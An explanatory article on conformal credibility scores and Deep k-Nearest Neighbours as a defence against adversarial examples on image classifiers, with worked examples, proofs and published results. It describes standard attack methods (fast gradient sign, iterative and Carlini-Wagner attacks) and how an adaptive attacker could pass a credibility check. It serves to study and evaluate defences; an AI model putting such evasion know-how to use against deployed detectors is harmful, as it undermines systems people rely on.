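# Credibility scores as a defence against adversarial examples

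## What is a credibility score, and which attacks is it meant to catch?

A credibility score is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well labelled data support a classifier's prediction on one input. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes, and it normally returns one of those classes whatever it receives. For example, a network that learned only handwritten digits will read a letter as a digit. A low credibility score indicates that the input fits badly with the data under every label. The idea comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed in the late 1990s. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed credibility as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a model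 misclassifies them. With this defence, the classifier refuses to answer when the score is too low.

### Why softmax probability gives no warning

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took an image that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with a probability of 57.7%. They moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3%, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

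Those percentages are softmax probabilities. The network computes a raw score zⱼ, called a logit, for each class j, and its last layer turns the logits into e^zⱼ / Σₖ e^zₖ. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula only compares the classes with one another. It has no term for how far the input lies from the training data, so a wide gap between the largest logit and the rest gives a probability near 1 whether the training set held a thousand similar images or none. Rejecting every prediction below 60% would have excluded the original panda image and accepted the altered one classified as a gibbon.

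The attack also worked on many images besides the panda. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used larger changes than on the panda and made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average probability of 97.6% on the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 87.15% and 96.6%.

They explained the effect by the largely linear behaviour of these networks. Take a single unit that multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the products, and let m be the average size of a weight. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by εmn, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise isn't aligned with the weights, so its effects mostly cancel out. Adversarial examples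 therefore fool models far more often than noise does, even when the noise is much larger, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, drawing on earlier work.

In the 2014 paper, a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits but gave its wrong answers low probabilities. This suggested that a better warning was possible, but such networks generalise poorly. Credibility can be seen as an attempt to get the same warning from a network that generalises well.

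### How researchers describe an attack

The usual measure of an alteration's size is a norm. If δᵢ is the change to pixel i, the ℓ2 norm, √(Σδᵢ²), is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any one pixel. With pixel values running from 0 for black to 1 for white, switching a single pixel from black to white gives 1 under both norms. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. A limit of 0.3 therefore means little unless the norm is stated. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used both norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, while acknowledging that neither matches human perception perfectly.

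A norm limit is one part of a threat model, which states what a defence is supposed to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to make the classifier output any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one chosen class (a targeted attack). The norm limit usually defines the attacker's capabilities, but for malware the requirement is that the altered program still does its damage.

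The attacker's knowledge matters most for credibility. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses a definition that also includes the training data, which fits here because credibility depends on stored examples as well as on the network. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most query the model or build a substitute for it. Substitutes are useful because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an image made to fool one model frequently fools another. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photographs on paper and fooled a phone's camera app without access to the model inside it.

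An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider this the only test of much value. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the mechanism works and should keep at most a small, replaceable secret, such as a key. In their view, a defence must at least stop attackers who do not know about it, but doing so does not indicate how well it will work later.

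Three standard attacks recur in the experiments on credibility:

- The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the network's loss on the true label, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss.
- The basic iterative method, from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats that step many times at a smaller size and clips the image after each one so that no pixel strays more than ε from its original value.
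- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, by minimising ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where the penalty f keeps falling until the target class's logit leads all the others by a margin κ that the attacker sets.

All three attacks work only on the network's own outputs. None contains a term for credibility, so unless modified, they simulate an attacker who is not trying to get past a credibility check.

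### From strangeness to credibility

In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) modified the support-vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, to give a measure of the evidence for each prediction. In *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999) defined confidence and credibility in a form that is still standard.

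A credibility score is based on a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly an input with a candidate label fits earlier labelled data. Saunders and colleagues used a by-product of the support-vector calculation that is large for hard-to-classify examples. Many other measures also work, such as the distance from the input to the nearest training example with the candidate label. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) points out that one has to compare the score with those of other examples to learn how unusual the input is.

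The 1999 method retrained the machine for every new input and every candidate label, which would cost far too much with a deep network. Papernot and McDaniel therefore used a later variant that holds back a calibration set, labelled data that play no part in training. The defender computes the nonconformity score of each calibration example with its true label, once, and keeps the list. For a new input x and a candidate label j with score α(x, j), the conformal p-value is

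pⱼ(x) = (number of calibration scores ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of calibration scores).

A p-value of 0.02 means that 2% of the calibration examples fit their own labels at least as badly as x fits label j. The predicted label is the one with the largest p-value. Credibility is that p-value, and confidence is one minus the second largest. (The 1999 formula also counts the new example itself, so its p-values never reach zero, but the difference is negligible with several hundred calibration examples.) In many machine-learning papers, including the one with the panda, "confidence" means softmax probability, which is a different number.

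A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the labels are "cat" and "dog", the nonconformity score is the distance to the nearest training image with the candidate label, and the ten calibration scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.9. The classifier is then given three new images.

| New image | Score as cat | Score as dog | p-value, cat | p-value, dog | Credibility | Confidence |
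| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary cat | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| A blurred animal | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A teapot | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The prediction is "cat" each time. Confidence is lower for the blurred animal because both labels are plausible. For the teapot, only one calibration score (1.9) is at least as high as its score of 1.5 for "cat", so credibility is 0.1. No calibration score reaches 2.4, its score for the other label, so confidence is at its maximum. High confidence means only that the alternatives fit badly. If credibility is low, the predicted label fits badly too, and the most likely explanation is that the image belongs to neither class.

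What a credibility score can catch depends heavily on the nonconformity score. In *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, Gammerman and Vovk (2008) suggest, as one option, dividing the distance to the nearest examples with the candidate label by the distance to the nearest examples with any other label. This ratio works well for ambiguous inputs, but it discards scale. An image at distance 1 from the nearest cat and 4 from the nearest dog gets a score of 0.25 as a cat, and so does an image at distances of 1,000 and 4,000. Because their scores are equal, the two images also get the same p-value.

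The teapot pattern also appears in real data. Gammerman and Vovk trained on 7,291 handwritten digits from US mail, and their method read one test image of a 6 as a 4, with 98.93% confidence and 1.43% credibility. The correct label had a p-value of 0.38%, so no rule for choosing among the ten labels by p-value would have corrected the prediction, and declining to answer was the sensible response. Saunders and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern on a smaller scale. They trained on 500 digits to separate 8s from everything else, and their method got three of 100 test digits wrong. Confidence in the three errors ranged from 95% to 99%, and credibility from 0.8% to 4.6%. They printed scores only for the errors, so their table doesn't show how many of the 97 correct readings scored as low.

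Conformal evaluation, which *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) applied to malware detection, defines credibility differently. A separate classifier makes the prediction, and credibility is the p-value of the label it chose, even if another label has a larger one. If two labels have p-values of 0.32 and 0.08, conformal prediction always reports a credibility of 0.32, but conformal evaluation reports 0.08 if the classifier chose the second label. It therefore also flags cases where the classifier's label isn't the one with the largest p-value.

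### The rejection rule and its two errors

The defence accepts a prediction if its credibility is at least a threshold t and rejects the input otherwise. A rejected input might go to a human reviewer. Barbero and colleagues quarantine suspect apps for analysis and set a separate threshold for each class. Saunders and colleagues had already proposed such a filter in 1999, with a higher threshold where mistakes are more serious, but they designed it for ordinary misreadings rather than attacks.

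The rule can make two kinds of error. A false rejection is a legitimate input whose credibility falls below t, and a missed attack is an adversarial example whose credibility is at least t. Raising t reduces missed attacks but increases false rejections. In the toy case, t = 0.05 lets the teapot through as a cat. Raising t to 0.3 stops it, but also rejects a legitimate image as unusual as either of the two strangest calibration examples, unless the other label fits it better. If legitimate inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data, so that every ordering of the examples is equally likely (Shafer and Vovk, 2007, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*), theory limits false rejections to roughly a share t of legitimate inputs. It sets no such limit on missed attacks. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false rejection rate, since a defender can catch every attack by rejecting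 everything.

To fool a plain classifier, an attacker only needs a small change to the input that produces a wrong label. Under the rejection rule, the altered input must also keep its credibility at t or above. Most of the later experiments try to measure how much harder this second condition makes the attack.

Low credibility can indicate a natural outlier as well as an attack. Gammerman and Vovk expected it for a letter among digits, or for a digit in unusual handwriting. Papernot and McDaniel applied the idea to adversarial examples, arguing that any trustworthy prediction needs support from the training data, and that a lack of support should show up in the score whether it was caused by accident or by an attacker. They say a low score means that an input is ambiguous or adversarial, but it can't be used to tell which.

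A credibility score that catches outliers may not catch attacks. Outliers occur independently of the defence, so a tester can collect a sample and estimate how many get past the threshold. An attacker deliberately searches for inputs that get past it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. An attacker who can follow the model's gradients doesn't have to rely on chance, and needs only one input that is misclassified but gets a high credibility score.

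## What does the conformal guarantee promise, and why does an attack void it?

The conformal guarantee limits false rejections. If a new input is exchangeable with the calibration data, its credibility falls below a threshold t with probability at most t. This holds for any classifier, nonconformity score and number of calibration examples, but it doesn't cover an input that an attacker has chosen by taking the score into account.

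### The proof

Take n calibration examples and compute each one's nonconformity score with its true label. Let S be the score of the new input with its own true label, which the defender doesn't know. The proof uses the version of the p-value that counts the new example too:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ S) / (n + 1).

For p to be at most t, S must be among the k highest of all n + 1 scores, where k is t(n + 1) rounded down. Under exchangeability, S is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks, so this happens with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is at most t. With 19 calibration examples and t = 0.1, S must be one of the two highest of 20 scores. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) gives the proof in this form and calls it well known.

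Credibility is the largest p-value over all labels, so it is never lower than p, the p-value of the true label. If a legitimate input has credibility below t, its p is also below t, which happens with probability at most t.

This argument requires a scoring rule that the defender fixed without using the calibration examples, which is why those examples are kept out of training. It also requires credibility to be the highest p-value over all labels. In conformal evaluation, credibility is instead the p-value of the label the classifier chose, which can be anything when the classifier mislabels a legitimate input. The bound on false rejections then rises to t plus the classifier's error rate.

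### The missing "+1" and tied scores

Papernot and McDaniel leave out the "+1" and divide by n. They used 750 calibration images for MNIST, so a p-value of at most 0.1 means that at most 75 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. The new score is then among the 76 highest of 751, and the bound is 76/751, or 10.12%. If the defender rejects only p-values below 0.1, the bound is 75/751, which is just under 10%.

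Omitting the "+1" matters more at very small thresholds. With it, no p-value can be below 1/751, about 0.13%, so a threshold of 0.1% would never reject anything. Without it, a p-value can be zero, and the same threshold can reject up to 0.13% of legitimate inputs.

When scores tie, the probability that p is at most t can be much lower than t. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that if no two scores are equal, this probability is exactly k/(n + 1), which is within 1/(n + 1) of t. Papernot and McDaniel's score counts neighbouring training points with a different label, so it is always a whole number and many inputs can share it.

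Suppose that 700 of the 750 calibration scores are 0 and the other 50 are higher. An input that scores 0 with at least one label then has a credibility of 1, and every other input has a credibility of at most 51/751, or about 0.07. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore reject the same inputs. Either would probably reject no more than about 7% of legitimate inputs, even though the bound for the 0.9 threshold is 90%.

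### What the bound averages over

The probability in the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over inputs, but a defender usually has only one calibration set. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier result to quantify how much the false alarm rate varies between calibration sets. Without ties, the rate for a given set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For n = 750 and t = 0.1, the mean is just under 10% and the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, so an unlucky defender could have a rate of 12%. The relative spread is wider at lower thresholds. Even with 1,600 calibration points, a threshold of 1% can produce a false alarm rate above 1.5%.

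To fix this, they increase each p-value enough that the bound holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration points, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. Fewer inputs then fall below the threshold, so the test misses more outliers.

The guarantee also averages over classes. If there are ten equally common classes and t = 0.1, a defence could reject every image of one class and none of the others without breaking the bound. The defence can fix this by comparing each candidate label only with calibration examples of that label, as long as each class has enough examples.

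### Why an attack falls outside the guarantee

The proof uses exchangeability only to show that S is equally likely to take any position in the list. A white-box attacker can compute the list, alter the input, check the credibility, and keep adjusting until some wrong label scores well. This search determines the final input's position in the list, and the proof gives no probability for a position reached that way.

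If the attacker leaves the training and calibration data alone, the bound still holds for legitimate inputs, even when they arrive mixed with attacks. These inputs are still exchangeable with the calibration data, so the defence rejects at most a share t of them on average.

Conformal methods more often produce a prediction set, which lists every label whose p-value exceeds t and contains the true label with probability at least 1 − t. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) describes how this guarantee fails. The defender calibrates on clean data, but the attack raises the true label's nonconformity score, so the probability that the set contains the true label can fall to zero. To get past a rejection rule, the attacker also needs a wrong label that fits well, because if every label fitted badly, credibility would be low and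 the defence would reject the input.

A defence that satisfies the guarantee but catches no attacks is easy to build. Suppose a classifier uses only the animal in the middle of a photograph, while the nonconformity score, for every label, is the brightness of one corner pixel. Assume that no two photographs have the same brightness there. With 999 calibration photographs and t = 0.1, the defence rejects a legitimate photograph if its corner is among the 99 brightest of the 1,000 (the calibration photographs plus the new one), so it rejects exactly 9.9% of legitimate photographs. An attacker can take any photograph that the defence accepts and alter the animal without touching the corner. The credibility stays the same, so the defence accepts the altered photograph too.

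Nobody would choose that score, but a more natural one can fail in the same way. One example is a nonconformity score of one minus the softmax probability of the candidate label, which is close to an option that Barbero and colleagues list for neural networks. With GoogLeNet's probabilities, the lowest score across all labels is 0.423 for the original panda photograph and 0.007 for the altered one. A lower score never gives a lower p-value. The altered photograph's credibility is therefore at least as high as the original's, whatever the calibration data, and any threshold that accepts the original also accepts the altered one.

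Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying conformal prediction, even though the guarantee holds for any score. In a defence against attacks, only the score can distinguish adversarial inputs from clean ones. The conformal step just converts the score to a scale on which the defender can set a false alarm rate.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no general guarantee of detecting outliers is possible without conditions on the data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds that error-free detection is impossible in general when legitimate data and outliers can overlap, and obtains positive results under assumptions such as a minimum distance τ between the two. An attacker with a norm limit of ε produces adversarial examples within ε of a legitimate input, so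 that assumption fails whenever ε is smaller than τ.

Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples*, studies a simpler problem, in which an attacker who knows the test alters a sequence of random observations. He derives thresholds beyond which no test with a capped false alarm rate can detect the change. Some conformal methods do have guarantees that hold under attack, but only for alterations up to a stated size.

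### How many rejected inputs are attacks?

Suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs, 10 of which are attacks. The defender sets t = 0.1, and the defence rejects 10% of the legitimate inputs, the most the bound allows, and 80% of the attacks. It then rejects 999 legitimate inputs and 8 attacks, so a human reviewer would have to examine about 126 rejected inputs for each attack found. The other two attacks would be among the 8,993 accepted inputs.

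A lower threshold helps, at least on paper:

| Threshold t | Legitimate inputs rejected | Attacks rejected | Share of rejected inputs that are attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 999 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | about 100 | 8 | 7% |
| 0.001 | about 10 | 8 | 44% |

The table keeps the detection rate at 80% throughout, which favours the defence because lowering the threshold can only reduce the number of attacks caught. The size of the reduction depends on the nonconformity score.

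The example also shows why a credibility of 0.05 doesn't mean a 95% chance of an attack. Barbero and colleagues come close to this reading by treating low credibility as a high probability that an app has drifted away from the training data. A p-value is the probability of a score at least this extreme if the input is legitimate. To calculate the probability of an attack, we also need to know how common attacks are and how often they receive a credibility this low. Their reading may do little harm where drift is widespread, as it can be with malware, but it would be badly wrong if only one input in a thousand were an attack.

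### Testing many inputs at once

Bates and colleagues limit false alarms by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are legitimate. In the example with t = 0.1, this share is over 99%. They use the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (1995), which sets the cut-off based on all the p-values together. With m inputs and a target rate α, it finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values.

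Their tests use one score per input instead of one per label. A defender could get such a score by taking the lowest nonconformity score over all labels, for both calibration examples and new inputs.

The p-values aren't independent, since they share a calibration set. If that set's scores happen to be low, every new input looks stranger than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is of a positive kind under which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α on average. The same dependence can invalidate other methods, such as Fisher's combination test, which pools p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many new inputs as calibration points, the test's nominal 5% false alarm rate rises to 20.5% in large samples.

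Controlling false discoveries requires a lot of calibration data when attacks are rare. With 10,000 inputs and α = 0.1, the procedure can flag ten inputs only if their p-values are all at most 0.0001. But with 750 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/751, and the procedure can use a cut-off that high only if it flags at least 134 inputs. That would require 134 inputs with p-values of 1/751, or 267 with p-values of at most 2/751, and so on. At each level, only about a tenth of the inputs needed would have such low p-values by chance, and ten attacks are too few to reach the required number, so the procedure would almost always flag nothing.

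*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) gives a rule of thumb for the calibration size needed, m/(αk), where k is the number of detectable outliers. That comes to 10,000 examples for ten detectable attacks and 100,000 for one.

Even with enough data, a low false discovery rate is compatible with missing everything. Bates and colleagues tested their method on seven standard data sets, using an isolation forest, a common outlier detector based on decision trees. Outliers made up 10% of each test set, and the target false discovery rate was 20%. These are the average results for ordinary conformal p-values:

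| Data set | False discovery rate | Outliers caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALOI | 2.5% | 0% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 17.6% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 41.7% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 67.9% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 75.4% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 98.1% |

The false discovery rate was always close to or below the target, but the share of outliers caught ranged from none to nearly all. None of these outliers were designed to fool the isolation forest, so the last column doesn't indicate how well the method would work against an adaptive attack.

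The theorem allows the outliers to come from any distribution and to depend on one another, but the legitimate inputs must be independent of each other and of the calibration data. The false discovery rate is an average, so the proportion of false discoveries in a particular batch can be much higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds that proportion instead. *Almost Controlled* (2026) examines weighted p-values, which count some calibration examples more heavily than others, usually to correct for a known difference between old and new data. With weighting, the false discovery rate is only approximately controlled and can depend on the outliers. In one calculated case with 32 inputs and a 10% target, a particular pattern of outliers raised the rate to 11.1%.

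An attacker who can alter legitimate inputs does far more damage. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, consider an adversary who sees all the p-values and then changes a few to make some ordinary inputs look strange. The cut-off αk/m rises with the number of flagged inputs, so each p-value the adversary lowers also makes other inputs easier to flag.

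They tried this on credit card data with the method of Bates and colleagues, using 900 genuine transactions, 100 frauds and a 10% target. Changing 20 of the 1,000 p-values raised the average share of false alarms among flagged transactions from 9% to 31%, and the number flagged from 58 to 89. Changing one p-value raised the share only from 9% to 10%.

In simulations, the damage depended on how easily the outliers could be distinguished from legitimate inputs. When they were indistinguishable, the procedure normally flagged nothing, so a single planted p-value was enough to make almost every discovery false. This adversary wants to overwhelm the reviewers, whereas someone trying to get an adversarial example past a credibility check wants the opposite, a high p-value on a wrong label. Both succeed by choosing inputs after seeing the scores.

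## How does a deep nearest-neighbour classifier compute credibility, and what did its first tests find?

Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) finds the training examples that a neural network processes most like a new input, and bases credibility on how many of them disagree with the predicted label. When Papernot and McDaniel tested it in 2018, credibility was low for most natural outliers and most adversarial examples, but the three standard attacks they used did not account for credibility. In *p-DkNN* (2022), Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues found that most images altered by one such attack passed a threshold set to accept about 90% to 96% of legitimate images.

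### From network layers to a p-value

Papernot and McDaniel train a network in the usual way and change only how it makes predictions. A network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called a representation. Early layers detect simple shapes and colours, and later layers combine these into features of whole objects. The MNIST network has four layers, whose outputs contain 12,544, 3,200, 128 and 10 numbers, and the last 10 are the logits.

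DkNN then works as follows:

1. Run every training image through the trained network, and store each layer's output together with the image's label.
2. Run the new input x through the network. At each layer, find the k = 75 training images whose stored outputs are most similar to the output for x.
3. For each candidate label j, count the neighbours that have a different label, and add up the counts over all layers. The total is the nonconformity score α(x, j).
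4. Compare these scores with the calibration scores to get each label's p-value, and from those the prediction and its credibility, in the usual conformal way.

In symbols, let Ω_λ be the list of labels of the 75 neighbours at layer λ. Then

α(x, j) = Σ_λ (number of labels in Ω_λ that differ from j).

The similarity measure is the cosine, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Comparing x with every training image at every layer would be slow, so the search uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into groups so that similar ones tend to fall in the same group. This can miss some of the true neighbours.

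With four layers there are 300 neighbours, each voting for one label, so the score α(x, j) is 300 minus the number of votes for j. The label with the most votes has the lowest score and the largest p-value, so it becomes the prediction, and the calibration set affects only the credibility.

Papernot and McDaniel used three datasets: MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). They held back 750 calibration images for each of the first two and 850 for GTSRB. The traffic-sign network has a fifth layer, so each of its inputs gets 375 votes. DkNN classified test images about as accurately as the plain network, getting 99.1% right against 99.2% on MNIST, 90.9% against 90.6% on SVHN, and 93.6% against 93.4% on GTSRB.

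### A worked example with 300 votes

The table shows four invented images of a handwritten 7. Each layer's entry gives the votes for 7, then the votes for 3. Any remaining votes go to other digits. The 750 calibration scores are also invented but roughly match published results.

| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Prediction | Score | Credibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
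| Typical 7 | 75, 0 | 75, 0 | 75, 0 | 75, 0 | 7 | 0 | 750/750 = 1 |
| Slightly odd 7 | 69, 0 | 75, 0 | 75, 0 | 75, 0 | 7 | 6 | 206/750 = 0.27 |
| 7 after a weak attack | 75, 0 | 70, 2 | 55, 15 | 0, 75 | 7 | 100 | 30/750 = 0.04 |
| 7 after a stronger attack | 60, 5 | 40, 25 | 10, 60 | 0, 75 | 3 | 135 | 15/750 = 0.02 |

The plain network would probably classify both attacked images as 3s, because their last-layer outputs lie among those of 3s. With DkNN, the weak attack doesn't change the label, because the earlier layers outvote the last one by 200 to 92. The stronger attack does change it, but 135 of the 300 neighbours disagree with the new label. Only 15 calibration images have that many disagreeing neighbours, so a credibility threshold of 0.1 rejects the prediction. The same threshold also rejects the correct prediction for the weakly attacked image.

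The slightly odd 7 has 98% of the votes, but its credibility is only 0.27. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) found a similar result with the same network design in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, where about 98% agreement gave a credibility of 0.275 and full agreement gave 1.

Credibility drops so quickly because most clean digits have no dissenting votes. In an earlier reimplementation, reported in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) found that around 55% of clean MNIST test images had a credibility between 0.9 and 1. Nonconformity scores are whole-number counts of dissenting votes, so these were almost certainly the images with unanimous neighbours. If 55% of the calibration images are also unanimous, one dissenting vote lowers credibility from 1 to 0.45, with no possible value in between. With 55% of test images at 1 and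 the rest spread evenly between 0 and 0.45, mean credibility would be about 0.65, close to the 0.664 they measured.

However, an altered input can pass without a unanimous vote from its neighbours. With 750 calibration images and a threshold of 0.1, it passes if its score is no higher than the 75th-highest calibration score. The defence therefore depends on how many dissenting votes the highest-scoring tenth of legitimate images receive. If legitimate images are hard to classify, that number is high, and an altered input can pass with more dissenting votes.

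### Why early layers should expose an attack

An adversarial example looks almost the same as the original image and starts out close to it. By the last layer, the altered image lies among training images of the wrong class, so its neighbours must switch from one class to the other in between. Papernot and McDaniel explain the switch as a gradual build-up, in which each layer magnifies the small disturbance from the layer before. The disturbance is still small at the first layer, so most of the neighbours at that layer should still belong to the original class, and each of these counts as a vote against the wrong label.

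To replace those neighbours with ones from another class, an attacker has to change the simple features that the first layer detects. Papernot and McDaniel expected this to be hard to do without visibly changing what the image shows.

Papernot and Frosst (2019), in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, illustrate the build-up with an interactive example. As the reader strengthens the attack, the neighbours move to the wrong class, starting at the output layer and ending at the first layer. Sitawarin and Wagner show a similar pattern for a 6 altered so that the classifier labels it a 5. They display the five nearest neighbours at each of the four layers, and for the clean digit all 20 are 6s. For the altered versions, the first-layer neighbours are still mostly 6s and almost all the last-layer neighbours are 5s, even though these attacks were aimed at DkNN itself.

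But clean images also have mixed neighbours in the early layers. Papernot and McDaniel counted how many different labels appeared among the 75 neighbours at each layer of the traffic-sign network. The number fell from the first layer to the last for both clean and attacked images, although attacked images had more labels in the lower layers. Early disagreement on clean images raises the calibration scores, which makes the same disagreement on an attacked image look less unusual. The argument should therefore hold best on data such as MNIST, where even a nearest-neighbour vote on the raw pixels is about 96% accurate.

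Adding up the mismatched neighbours across layers also discards information about which layers they came from. Suppose all 75 first-layer neighbours have labels that differ from the prediction, and all the neighbours in later layers have labels that match it. An attack should produce this pattern, which scores 75. An ambiguous but legitimate image with about 19 mismatched neighbours at each layer gets the same score. If the 75th-highest calibration score is 75 or more, an adversarial image can pass a credibility threshold of 0.1 even when none of its first-layer neighbours match the predicted label.

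### The score ignores distance

DkNN counts the labels of the nearest neighbours but, as Sitawarin and Wagner point out, ignores their distances once it has found them. Every input has 75 nearest training images at each layer, even if all of them are far away. A remote input on the same side as one class can have all 300 of its neighbours across the layers from that class, giving it a score of 0 and a credibility of 1. Cosine similarity loses further information, because doubling every number in a layer's output leaves the neighbours at that layer unchanged.

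Papernot and McDaniel wrote that confidence, by which they broadly meant support from the training data, can be seen as an estimate of the distance between an input and the training points. The count of dissenting labels measures whether the input lies between classes, not how far it is from the training points. Lying between classes is often a sign that a prediction is unreliable, but it isn't the only one.

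Dziedzic, Papernot and colleagues demonstrated the problem with points in a plane. They trained a small network to separate three round clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1, and set the thresholds for DkNN and softmax probability so that each method accepted 96.5% of ordinary points. Both methods then accepted 100% of the points from a new cluster centred 10 units beyond one of the training clusters. When the new points came from a small, tight cluster in the gap between the training clusters, DkNN accepted 99.9% of them and softmax accepted 91.5%.

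Their replacement, p-DkNN, adds a distance check that rejects an input if it lies too far outside the region spanned by known examples of the predicted class. With this check, p-DkNN rejected every point in both new clusters. All the rejections in the remote cluster came from the distance check.

Other methods build distance into their scores. Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, apply the same p-value formula as DkNN, but their nonconformity score comes from a model that weights training examples by distance. An example at distance d gets a weight of e^(−d²), which is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. The detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) doesn't use labels and rejects an input if its k-th nearest neighbour is too far away. It first scales all representations to length 1, so it too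 ignores their original length.

A norm limit stops an attacker from moving an image far in pixel space, but later layers can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in the representation. If an attack pushes the representation far past the training images of the wrong class, DkNN doesn't lower the credibility score for the extra distance.

### Tests on legitimate images

Papernot and McDaniel first checked how credibility behaves on ordinary test images. They sorted predictions into ten groups by score and plotted each group's accuracy in reliability diagrams. In their ideal diagram, accuracy matches the score, so about 35% of predictions with credibility between 0.3 and 0.4 would be correct. Softmax probabilities came closer to this ideal, but nearly all of them were above 0.8. Credibility scores were more spread out, particularly on SVHN, which has many hard-to-read images.

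That ideal doesn't suit a p-value. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, note that p-values for natural inputs are spread roughly uniformly between 0 and 1. About a tenth of legitimate images will therefore have p-values below 0.1, even if the classifier is almost always right.

In Sitawarin and Wagner's reimplementation, the DkNN was 98.83% accurate on clean MNIST images, but with a credibility threshold of 0.1, only 91.15% of the images were both accepted and correctly classified. The threshold therefore rejected 7.68% of the images despite a correct prediction. Wrong predictions made up only 1.17% of the total, so even if the threshold rejected all of them, at least 86% of the rejected predictions were correct.

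High credibility scores helped find labelling errors in the datasets. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images that DkNN labelled differently from the dataset, but with high credibility. They found a 4 labelled as a 9 in MNIST and a 5 labelled as a 1 in SVHN, along with some ambiguous images. They found no mislabelled traffic signs.

### Tests on natural outliers

For outliers, Papernot and McDaniel gave the MNIST network images from notMNIST, a set of letters from A to J in computer fonts, and gave the SVHN network the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They also rotated each network's own test images by 45 degrees. These were the average scores:

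| Network trained on | Outliers | Mean softmax probability | Mean credibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

Credibility was lower than softmax probability in all four tests. The paper's summary says that credibility was below 10% on such inputs, but this was true only in the two MNIST tests.

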